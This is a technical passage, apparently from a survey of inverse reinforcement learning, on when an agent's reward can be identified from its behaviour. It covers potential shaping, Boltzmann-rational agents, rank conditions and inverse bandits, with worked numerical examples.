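Some of the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to the agent's decisions in any MDP. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an infinite run of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms have a discounted sum of

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

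Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After t steps, this leaves −Φ(s₀) and a term that shrinks to zero with γᵗ if the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward from a starting state s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policies remain the best.

In the two-state example, let the true reward be zero everywhere, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1.

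| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

An agent with this reward is still indifferent, although someone who read only the last column might think that it enjoys moving to B and then regrets being there. If it starts in A and stays forever, it gets a total of 0. If it moves to B and stays there, it gets 0.5 and then −0.5 in every later step, which also has a discounted sum of 0. From B, every plan is worth −1.

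Shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity in an optimal agent's reward. If rewards in the two-state example can depend on the action, there are four unknown numbers. Observing that the agent switches in A and stays in B gives two inequalities between them, which leave a four-dimensional region of possible rewards. Shaping and rescaling a given reward usually reach only a three-dimensional part of this region, because only the two potentials and one scale factor can vary. The rest of the region contains rewards that have the same best policy but differ in how bad they make the alternatives.

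### An agent that makes mistakes

The observer learns much more from a Boltzmann-rational agent, whose mistakes show how much worse the other options are. In a bandit, its probability π(a) of taking arm a is proportional to exp(f(a)/τ), so comparing two arms gives

f(a) − f(b) = τ log(π(a)/π(b)).

Suppose τ = 1 and the agent takes three arms with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first arm's mean reward is then higher than the second's by log 3.5 ≈ 1.25 and higher than the third's by log 7 ≈ 1.95. The observer learns only these gaps, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

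The observer needs a reasonable number of mistakes to make these estimates. After 1,000 choices, the observer has seen the worst arm about 100 times and can estimate its gap of 1.95 with a standard error of about 0.11. An agent that makes fewer mistakes reveals much less. At τ = 0.05, our shop would charge $4 only about once in 160,000 days, since e^(0.60/0.05) is about 163,000. As τ falls to zero, the observer can learn only the inequalities that an optimal agent reveals.

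### The full set of compatible rewards

In an MDP, a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices depend on each action's long-run value, Q(s, a). In the standard model, the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is τ times the entropy of its choice in each state. Its values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

and its policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ). Taking the logarithm of the policy and substituting for Q gives

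R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer can learn π from the agent's choices but doesn't know V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything. For any function v that gives each state a number, the reward

R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the agent behave exactly as observed, and no other rewards do.

To check that every v works, suppose that the agent has this reward and that its values are V = v. Then Q(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for V gives v(s) plus τ times the log of Σₐ π(a|s), which is just v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. Kang shows that each application of the two value equations multiplies the largest difference between two candidate solutions by at most γ, so there can't be another solution. Therefore V = v, and the resulting policy is π.

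Any two rewards in this family differ by u(s) − γE[u(s′)] for some function u, which is potential shaping with Φ = −u. So for a Boltzmann-rational agent with known τ, γ and dynamics, shaping is the only ambiguity. This includes adding the same amount to every reward, which happens when u is constant. Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the ambiguity by counting dimensions. With n states and k actions, a reward function has nk values, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free values. For 100 states and 4 actions, the agent's behaviour fixes 300 of the 400 dimensions.

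Suppose an agent in the two-state example heads for B 90% of the time, by switching in A or staying in B. With τ = 1 and γ = 0.5, all three of these rewards produce this behaviour:

| State and action | Probability | Payment on arrival in B | Payment one step later | log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to B | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Stay in A | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −2.30 |
| Stay in B | 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 | −0.11 |
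| Switch from B to A | 0.1 | 0 | 4.39 | −2.30 |

Under the first reward, the agent gets 2.20 for any move that ends in B. Under the second, it gets 4.39 for each step that it begins in B. A reward of 4.39 one step from now is worth 2.20 now, so the agent values the two equally. However long an observer watches, it can't tell whether the agent is rewarded for moving to B or one step later. It can sometimes find out by observing the same agent with a different discount factor or in a different environment.

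The last column sets v to zero, which leaves log π as the reward. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, call log π a pseudo-reward and show that it can be used to compare the values of policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so the difference in value between two policies is the same under all compatible rewards. For an agent that starts in A, moving to B and staying there is worth 4.39 more than staying in A forever in all three columns. The observer can therefore work out how much the agent would lose by following a different policy in the same environment, without knowing the true reward.

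### The econometricians' version

Economists had reached the same conclusion two decades earlier. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied models of decisions such as when to retire or have children. In these models, each option's payoff includes a random shock that the researcher can't see, and these shocks take the place of the noise in a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices.

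Magnac and Thesmar credit Rust (1994) with showing that such models are generally not identifiable, and they determine exactly what the researcher must specify to identify them: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and people's present and future preferences for one reference option. Once these are fixed, only one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. If the researcher changes any of them, a different set of payoffs can fit just as well.

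What choices reveal about payoffs depends on whether people look ahead. If people care only about the present, their choices reveal the differences between the options' immediate payoffs, as in a bandit, but if they also care about the future, the data reveal only differences between whole courses of action. For example, a researcher can work out how much better it is to work this year, retire next year and then choose freely than to choose retirement in both years. To separate this year's payoff from the value of being in a different position next year, the researcher needs to know how people value the reference option, here retirement, in the future.

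As Magnac and Thesmar note, this also means that choices can't reveal the discount factor γ without further assumptions, because a model with γ = 0 can always explain the same behaviour. In the two-state example, an agent with γ = 0 that gets a reward of 2.20 for each move to B also moves there 90% of the time, so an observer might think it was planning ahead.

### When the agent has a deadline

The results so far assume that the agent acts forever. A deadline can remove the ambiguity if the observer knows when it is and the reward function stays the same until then. With a deadline after T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T), where s_T is the final state. The agent can influence s_T, so shaping can now change its behaviour.

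Observing the agent's last decision before the deadline, over enough repetitions, is enough to tell apart the two payment schemes from the last example. An agent that gets 2.20 on arrival in B still heads there 90% of the time at that step. If the payment comes one step later, it would arrive after the deadline, so the agent chooses at random.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out which MDPs let an observer identify the reward from the agent's choices. It distinguishes between learning the total reward of each course of action and learning the reward of each action in each state, in both cases up to a constant. If transitions are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state, the observer can learn the totals. In the paper's model, with τ = 1, the agent follows each complete course of action with probability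 proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The problem is then like a bandit whose arms are courses of action, and the log-ratio of any two arms' probabilities equals the difference between their total rewards.

To recover individual rewards from the totals, the observer must solve a system of linear equations, with one equation for each course of action. This works only if the agent can combine its actions in enough different ways. Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every state-action pair and arrows from each pair to those that can come next. Suppose the totals are known and every node is reachable from every other. Then the individual rewards are identifiable for a long enough deadline exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If the agent can reach every node in exactly T₀ steps from some starting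 node, a deadline of 2T₀ steps is long enough.

A shop whose seasons alternate between summer and winter is an example of a periodic environment. The owner's prices don't affect the seasons, so every cycle has an even length. Raising the reward of every summer action by $1,000 adds the same amount to the total reward of every plan, so we can't tell from the owner's choices whether they prefer summers to winters.

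A single action that leaves the state unchanged is enough to break such a pattern. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who uses a mouse's path through a maze to infer what it values should let the mouse stay where it is. They also give an algorithm that checks for periodicity in time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph.

Random transitions can make even the totals unidentifiable. In one of their examples, every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. One state gives a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent can't make that state more likely, so it chooses actions at random. It would behave the same way if all the states gave the same reward.

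Cao and colleagues later extended the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward at the deadline. Their condition requires the agent's possible action sequences to produce sufficiently different patterns of time spent in each state. If the problem is deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough, which means two decisions in the two-state example. The last decision reveals how the two actions compare within each state, and the one before it reveals how A compares with B.

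### What the observer has to know already

The formula for the compatible rewards contains τ, γ and the transition probabilities, and a mistake in any of them leads to a wrong answer. The temperature τ can't be separated from the reward, since doubling both leaves every choice probability the same. van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting τ to 1, so they measure rewards in units of the agent's noise. This doesn't change the ratios between reward differences, so in the three-armed bandit the worst arm's gap is still about 1.55 times the middle arm's.

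An incorrect discount factor can also change the ratios. Suppose the observer knows that the agent in the two-state example gets a reward for each step it begins in B and none for steps it begins in A. The agent's preference for moving to B then comes entirely from future reward, so the reward per step must be log 9 divided by γ. The observer infers a reward of 4.39 if they assume γ = 0.5, but 2.44 if they assume γ = 0.9.

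The observer can often learn the transition probabilities by watching a noisy agent for long enough, because the agent eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. An optimal agent may never take some actions, so its behaviour doesn't show where they lead. Ng and Russell's condition requires the transition probabilities P_a for those actions too, so the observer has to get them from another source.

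The agent's choices depend on where it thinks its actions lead. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's expectations are correct. Suppose instead that the agent in A believes switching works only half the time, but still chooses to switch in 90% of cases. It must then value B over A by 8.79, and an observer who overlooks the mistaken belief would infer only half that difference.

### Learning compatible rewards from limited data

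In practice, the observer has to estimate the agent's choice probabilities from a finite record of its choices. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate how quickly the resulting errors in estimating an identifiable quantity shrink as the record grows.

van der Laan and colleagues estimate quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. They also cover an agent that would choose again after losing some of its options. Their method lets the observer fit the agent's policy with flexible machine-learning models, and then corrects for the main effect of the errors in that fit. Under suitable conditions, the error of the final estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observed trajectories, so four times as much data halves it. The method also gives valid confidence intervals, which flexible IRL methods generally lack.

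If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer only has to estimate the weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a method that looks for the weights under which the demonstrations score closest to the best achievable score. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. When transitions are deterministic and the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. When transitions are random, it is still unclear whether any method that runs in a reasonable time can be as accurate as the data allow.

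Their analysis also connects identifiability to the shape of the function the method minimises. If the function is completely flat in some direction, moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and no amount of data can determine them. If it curves upwards in every direction, the weights are identifiable. The guarantee counts errors less in the flatter directions, where the observer learns more slowly. For example, in a bandit with two arms and τ = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better arm. This is 0.25 for an agent that chooses at random and 0.0099 for one that picks the better arm 99% of the time, so estimating the gap between the arms equally well takes about 25 times as many choices from the second agent.

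Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, allow more general rewards and resolve the ambiguity by convention, choosing the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often each state and action occurs in the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent's long-run values are β-Hölder functions of a d-dimensional state, the same kind of smoothness as in the contextual bandits above. After N observed steps, the squared error is then at most of order N^(−2β/(2β + d)), up to logarithmic factors.

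For β = 2 and a million steps, this is about 0.000016 with one state dimension and 0.02 with ten, ignoring constants. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order when the shaping term is fixed in advance. Learning is therefore slow in high dimensions because the policy has to be estimated, and removing the ambiguity wouldn't speed it up.

For the agent that heads for B 90% of the time, their convention gives four rewards: in A, −2.37 for staying and −0.62 for switching; in B, 0.26 for staying and −1.49 for switching. With enough data, the estimate converges to these numbers whether the agent actually gets 2.20 on arrival in B or 4.39 one step later.

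## Which extra environments or restrictions on the reward make it identifiable?

One agent's behavior in one environment is usually compatible with many rewards. An observer can rule out some of them by watching how an agent with the same reward behaves in other environments, or by restricting the possible rewards in advance.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the first approach for agents that act optimally. They distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only how a reward is written down, for example in dollars or in cents, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental ambiguity arises when several rewards fit all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, so the right experiment can remove it.

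### What no environment can reveal

Amin and Singh consider rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. They call two rewards equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. They prove that two non-constant rewards R and R′ are equivalent exactly when R′ = αR + c for some positive number α and some constant c. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent, and every non-constant reward is equivalent to one that runs from 0 to 1.

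Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so no series of experiments can prove that an agent isn't indifferent. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the right answer only if the true reward isn't constant.

Potential shaping also leaves the best policies unchanged, but it isn't part of this equivalence class. On average, shaping adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for an action. If the agent's actions affect the expected potential of the next state, this amount depends on the action, so the shaped reward no longer depends only on the state. If they don't affect it, shaping can produce another reward that depends only on the state, such as one with an extra $1,000 for every summer day in the shop. But equivalent rewards must agree in every environment, and the extra $1,000 would matter in one where the owner can choose the season.

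### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities and sees the agent's choice in every state. Their algorithm starts by finding the best and worst states. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.

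The algorithm then places the other states between these extremes. In state s, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, where it then stays forever. It is indifferent when

R(s) = αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.

Suppose three states are worth $3.20, $3.60 and $4.20 a day. At α = 0.5, the gamble is worth $3.70 a day, so an agent in the middle state takes it. At α = 0.75, it is worth $3.45, so the agent stays. By repeatedly halving the interval, the experimenter converges on α = 0.6, which gives the middle state a rescaled reward of 0.4.

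With d states and a tolerance of ε, the algorithm needs on the order of log(d/ε) experiments, because each experiment runs a separate comparison in every state or pair of states and halves the remaining candidates or intervals. For ε = 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough for 100 states, and about 27 for 1,000 states.

### Choosing from a restricted menu

Most experimenters have much less control. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't let the mouse jump from one corner to another. For a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method that tracks the volume of the set of feasible rewards. At each step, it picks the environment where even the agent's least informative possible behaviour would rule out the most volume.

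An experiment never rules out more volume later than it would have earlier, because other experiments may already have excluded some of the same rewards. Amin and Singh use this to bound how many more experiments the greedy method needs than the best possible strategy. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a volume V in n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of V after n ln(V/ε) experiments. It therefore comes within 1% of V after about 4.6n experiments.

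They tested an approximate version on simulated 10-by-10 mazes, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With the best single maze they could find, the largest error on any square was more than 5. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method needed 16 mazes to do as well as the better random method did with 25.

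### A second discount factor or a second environment

If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, two settings can be enough. One agent's policy π leaves a free function v in the formula R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Suppose a second agent has the same reward and temperature, but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Both agents' formulas must give the same R, so

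τ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = v₂(s) − v₁(s) + γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The observer knows the left-hand side. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values of v₁ and v₂. Adding a constant to the reward shifts v₁ and v₂ without affecting the equations, so they always leave at least this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if this is the only ambiguity, the two policies identify the reward up to a constant.

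In the two-state example, an agent with γ = 0.5 heads for B 90% of the time, and the observer can't tell whether it gets 2.20 on arrival in B or 4.39 for each step it begins there. At γ = 0.9, an agent with the first reward still heads for B 90% of the time, because being in B brings no further advantage, while an agent with the second reward does so 98% of the time. But the two discount factors need to be far enough apart. At γ = 0.51, the agents would head for B 90.0% and 90.4% of the time, and the observer would need more than 20,000 choices to tell them apart. As Cao and colleagues point out, when the equations are close to having more than one solution, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

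Now suppose γ stays at 0.5 but switching fails half the time. An agent that gets 4.39 for each step it begins in B heads for B 81% of the time. If it instead gets 2.20 for choosing the action that heads for B, whether or not the action works, it still chooses that action 90% of the time. But if it gets the 2.20 only when it ends up in B, it heads for B 81% of the time, because this reward is again worth the same to the agent as 4.39 for each step it begins in B. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, changing the transition probabilities never reveals shaping, although changing γ still can.

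Cao and colleagues illustrated their theorem with a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Using only the policy for γ = 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the same fitting method recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

### The rank condition

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this result into a test that a computer can run. P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. The test places I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a) side by side for each action, then stacks the results for all the actions into one matrix. The two agents' behavior identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n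 − 1, one less than its number of columns.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank n − 1. This means that for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected next value.

In the two-state example, the matrix for staying has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix for switching has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is 1, as required. If the two states are summer and winter and the actions are prices, both actions have the same matrix. Their difference is then zero, which has rank 0, and observing the owner under a second discount factor gives no information about how the owner values the seasons.

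Rolland and colleagues prove that more agents wouldn't help either. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Any function of such a variable can be added to the reward without changing the agent's behavior, because it adds the same expected amount to every policy's return. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. For example, the weather could be wetter for one shopkeeper than for another, but neither can change it.

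In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition matrices, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. Suppose each estimated matrix is within 0.01 of the truth (in spectral norm), there are four actions, and the larger discount factor is 0.9. The condition certainly holds if the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix is above about 0.025.

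In their experiments, 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions all passed the test, with the required rank of 35. A 10-by-10 grid also passed, both with two levels of noise in the agent's movements and with two discount factors. When they added wind that the agent couldn't influence, the reward was never identifiable. Observing up to four agents under different winds narrowed down the possible rewards, but observing more agents didn't narrow them further. With four agents, any compatible reward was good enough to compute the best policy under a new wind distribution.

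The last test used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it can't control. With 400 states, the rank needed to be 799 but was 552.

### Restricting the reward

Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can replace the second agent. The formula for R must then give the same value for every action in a state, so for any two actions a and b,

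γ(E[v(s′)|s, a] − E[v(s′)|s, b]) = τ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

These equations determine v up to a constant if, for every non-constant function of the state, the agent's action affects its expected next value in at least one state. Rolland and colleagues note that the same condition applies to two discount factors in one environment. In the two-state example, the only fitting reward that depends on the state alone is 4.39 per step in B, plus any constant.

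The observer can sometimes also discover that the assumption is false. If the agent chose B 90% of the time from A but only 60% of the time from B, no state-only reward would fit, because both choices are between the same two next states.

For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of these links connects every pair of states. An environment with two states, summer and winter, fails this condition if they strictly alternate, because the agent can't reach both in one step from the same state.

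Another common restriction requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Two such rewards that fit the same behaviour must differ by a shaping term that is also a weighted sum of the features, and with few features there may be no such term. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues used sales, capital after depreciation, and investment as the features. Without the restriction, the observer could add any function of productivity to the firm's reward, but no weighted sum of these three features depends on productivity alone. With it, two environments were enough to identify the weights exactly, at 1, 1 and −1. The restriction also fixed the additive constant, because no weighted sum of the features is constant.

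If the reward can change over time, the observer faces a new unknown function v at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest explanation of behaviour up to a known deadline. One of their methods provably finds a reward with the fewest possible changes, and runs in polynomial time. It works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the agent's choices, then starts another.

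Without being given the features, the second method assumes that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few of them. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each time therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is a convex problem.

Both methods choose the simplest reward compatible with the observed behaviour, but that behaviour can't show that the true reward is the simplest. The first method also needs a lot of data. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid with five changes of reward, it found all five when given the exact policy. When given recorded trajectories instead, it found an average of about one change from 200,000 trajectories and 3.5 from a million, and it needed eight million to find all five.

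### Quadratic rewards with linear dynamics

A quadratic reward function in a bandit has three coefficients, and the exact mean rewards of three arms determine them. In IRL, the polynomial assumption leaves more ambiguity. Cao and colleagues analyse the case where the state s and the action a are real numbers and the reward is

R(s, a) = c₁s² + c₂sa + c₃a² + c₄s + c₅a + c₆.

In a simple version, the state moves according to s′ = ρs + κa + noise, where the noise has a fixed variance. A Boltzmann-rational agent then draws its action from a normal distribution with mean k₁s + k₂ and variance τk₃. The reward has six coefficients, but an observer can learn only the three numbers k₁, k₂ and k₃ from the policy, however long they watch.

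Because the reward is quadratic, the agent's value function is too, so we can write v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀. Substituting this into the formula for R and comparing coefficients gives

c₁ = −k₁²/(2k₃) + β₂(1 − γρ²)
c₂ = k₁/k₃ − 2β₂γρκ
c₃ = −1/(2k₃) − β₂γκ²
c₄ = −k₁k₂/k₃ + β₁(1 − γρ)
c₅ = k₂/k₃ − β₁γκ,

while c₆ can be anything. (The paper prints the 1 in c₄ with the wrong sign, but the equation it comes from gives the version here.)

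If γ = 0, the policy determines c₂, c₃ and c₅, the coefficients of the terms that contain the action, but gives no information about c₁ and c₄. If the agent cares about the future (γ > 0), the unknown β₂ and β₁ generally affect all five coefficients. The policy then restricts (c₁, c₂, c₃) to one line and (c₄, c₅) to another, but usually does not determine any single coefficient.

For example, let s be the amount by which a shop's stock exceeds its target and a the owner's adjustment, with ρ = κ = 1. The true reward is −s² − a², so the owner dislikes both being off target and making large adjustments. With γ = 2/3, the owner corrects half of the deviation on average, with variance τ/4. The observer can infer that

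(c₁, c₂, c₃) = (−1/2, −2, −2) + β₂(1/3, −4/3, −2/3).

The true coefficients (−1, 0, −1) correspond to β₂ = −3/2. Setting β₂ = 0 instead gives the reward −2(a + s/2)², which describes an owner who doesn't care about the stock and only likes to correct half of every deviation.

Now suppose a second owner has the same reward but γ = 3/8. This owner corrects only a third of the deviation, with variance τ/3, which gives

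(c₁, c₂, c₃) = (−1/6, −1, −3/2) + β₂(5/8, −3/4, −3/8),

where β₂ can take a different value from the first owner's. The two lines aren't parallel, and they meet only at (−1, 0, −1).

The linear terms work the same way. The first owner's behaviour would not change if we added s − 2a to the reward, so that each extra unit of stock earned 1 per period and cost 2 to order. At γ = 2/3, the future earnings from one more unit are worth 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 2, which covers the cost. At γ = 3/8, they are worth only 0.6, so the second owner would order less.

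Cao and colleagues prove that any two different discount factors identify such a reward up to a constant. The ratio of the β₂ terms in c₃ and c₁ changes with γ, as does the ratio of the β₁ terms in c₅ and c₄, so neither pair of lines can be parallel. The result requires κ ≠ 0, which their statement omits. If κ = 0, the agent can't influence the state, and c₁ and c₄ stay unknown.

The observer can also check here whether the reward depends only on the state. If it did, the agent would choose k₁ = −ρ/κ, which cancels the whole expected deviation at once. Neither shop owner does this, so their rewards must depend on the adjustments themselves.

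### Several imperfect demonstrators

The results so far assume that each agent is optimal or makes mistakes in a known way. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a known upper limit on how far each demonstrator's policy falls short of the best one. Each limit gives linear constraints on the reward, and the observer keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its limit, on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator has shown.

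The demonstrators needn't be close to optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the truly best policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward if the demonstrators' limits rule out all rewards under which it isn't. But someone has to supply these limits, and they must be close to the demonstrators' actual shortfalls. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so the method picks the remaining reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

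They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. When the reward was inferred from one demonstrator, the policy that is best under the true reward scored 0.389 below the optimum under the inferred reward. With 20 demonstrators, the gap was 0.043. For a method that fitted a single Boltzmann-type model to all the data, the gap only shrank from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a reward model on a small language model, using demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the reward model scored a fully correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% with one demonstrator.

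### Rewards in games

When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a Boltzmann-rational follower responds. Its main example is a ranger who wants to know what a poacher values in order to plan better patrols.

Suppose one poacher gets a reward of 4 in the north if the ranger is elsewhere and −2 if the ranger is there, while another gets 2 if the ranger is elsewhere and 0 if the ranger is there. Both get 0 in the south. If the ranger patrols the north half of the time, each poacher's expected reward there is 1, and at τ = 1 both go north 73% of the time. The ranger can't tell them apart, however long he keeps to this schedule. If he patrols the north 90% of the time instead, the first poacher goes there 20% of the time and the second 55%.

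Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single leader policy reveals enough for the leader to plan well, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore varies the leader's policy. After a warm-up, it repeatedly chooses the policy that should reveal the most about the follower's reward, given the current estimate. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader's loss from planning with the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to d/√K after K further observations, up to logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this dependence on K by more than logarithmic factors. The warm-up in the proof can be very long, because its length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to τ.

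## What does an agent reveal while it is still learning?

A shop that has settled on $6 reveals only that it considers $6 the best price, but the prices it charged earlier can reveal more. If the shop gave up on $8 after a week and on $4 after three months, then $4 was probably harder to tell apart from $6, so its mean reward was probably closer to that of $6. An observer who knows how the shop learns can use these times to estimate the rewards.

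### The inverse bandit problem

Guo and colleagues call this task the inverse bandit problem. A demonstrator plays a bandit with K arms for T rounds. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one arm has the highest mean reward. The observer sees which arm the demonstrator takes in each round but none of the rewards. It knows the highest mean but not which arm has it, and must estimate every arm's mean. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) had posed the same problem as a step towards a harder one, in which a robot also helps the demonstrator choose.

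The observer gets only one record, because the demonstrator learns only once. The demonstrator's choices also depend on each other, so the observer can't treat them as repeated draws from a fixed policy, as it could if the demonstrator had finished learning.

### A limit for every observer

Guo and colleagues first prove a limit that holds for every demonstrator and every method of inference. Suppose the rewards are 0 or 1, all the means are between 1/4 and 3/4, and the demonstrator takes a suboptimal arm n times, with expected value E[n]. Then there is a second bandit problem, differing only in that arm's mean, such that in at least one of the two problems the observer's expected error for the arm is at least

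(1/16) · min(1/√E[n], 1).

For 100 expected pulls, this is 0.00625. The constant is not tight, since even averaging 100 observed rewards whose true mean is near 1/2 typically gives an error of about 0.04.

In the second problem, the arm's mean is higher or lower by about 0.3/√E[n], or 0.03 for 100 pulls. The demonstrator can't reliably detect a difference that small from 100 random rewards, so an observer can't reliably work out from its choices which problem it faces. The same bound applies to an observer who sees all the rewards.

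A demonstrator with logarithmic regret pulls each suboptimal arm only about log T times, so the bound shrinks very slowly, like 1/√(log T). Halving it requires four times as many pulls of the arm, and therefore T⁴ rounds instead of T. If T is 10,000, that means 10¹⁶ rounds.

With two arms, the demonstrator's regret is the gap Δ times the number of pulls of the worse arm. The bound is then of order √(Δ/regret), so a demonstrator that loses little reward can't reveal much about how bad the worse arm is.

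### Regret alone is not enough

A demonstrator can have high regret and still reveal almost nothing about the rewards. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the arm with the highest average reward. Its regret is at most of order T^(2/3), so its average loss per round shrinks to zero as T grows. With a million rounds, it explores for 10,000 and then pulls the same arm 990,000 times.

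Suppose the agent has two arms, and the better one has a mean of 0.9. Whether the other has a mean of 0.5 or 0.8, the agent explores at random and then almost certainly commits to the better arm, so the record of its choices looks the same. The agent knows the worse arm's mean accurately from about 5,000 rewards, but its behaviour doesn't depend on that mean once the ranking is clear.

At the other extreme, a win-stay-lose-shift agent takes the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches to another arm at random after a reward of 0. As Chan and colleagues point out, each choice therefore reveals the previous reward exactly. If the agent stays with an arm after 90% of its pulls, the arm's mean is about 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.01 after 1,000 pulls. The observer learns these rewards without being told the best arm's mean, because this agent responds to absolute rewards and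 not just to differences between arms.

But win-stay-lose-shift is a poor way to earn rewards. With means of 0.9 and 0.5, the agent pulls the worse arm a sixth of the time in the long run. How much an observer can learn depends on how strongly the agent's choices respond to its rewards, so a bad learner may reveal more than a good one.

### Why counting pulls fails

Many good bandit algorithms take a suboptimal arm about c · log T/Δ² times, where the constant c depends on the algorithm and may differ between arms. This suggests estimating each gap as

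C₀ · √(log T/n)

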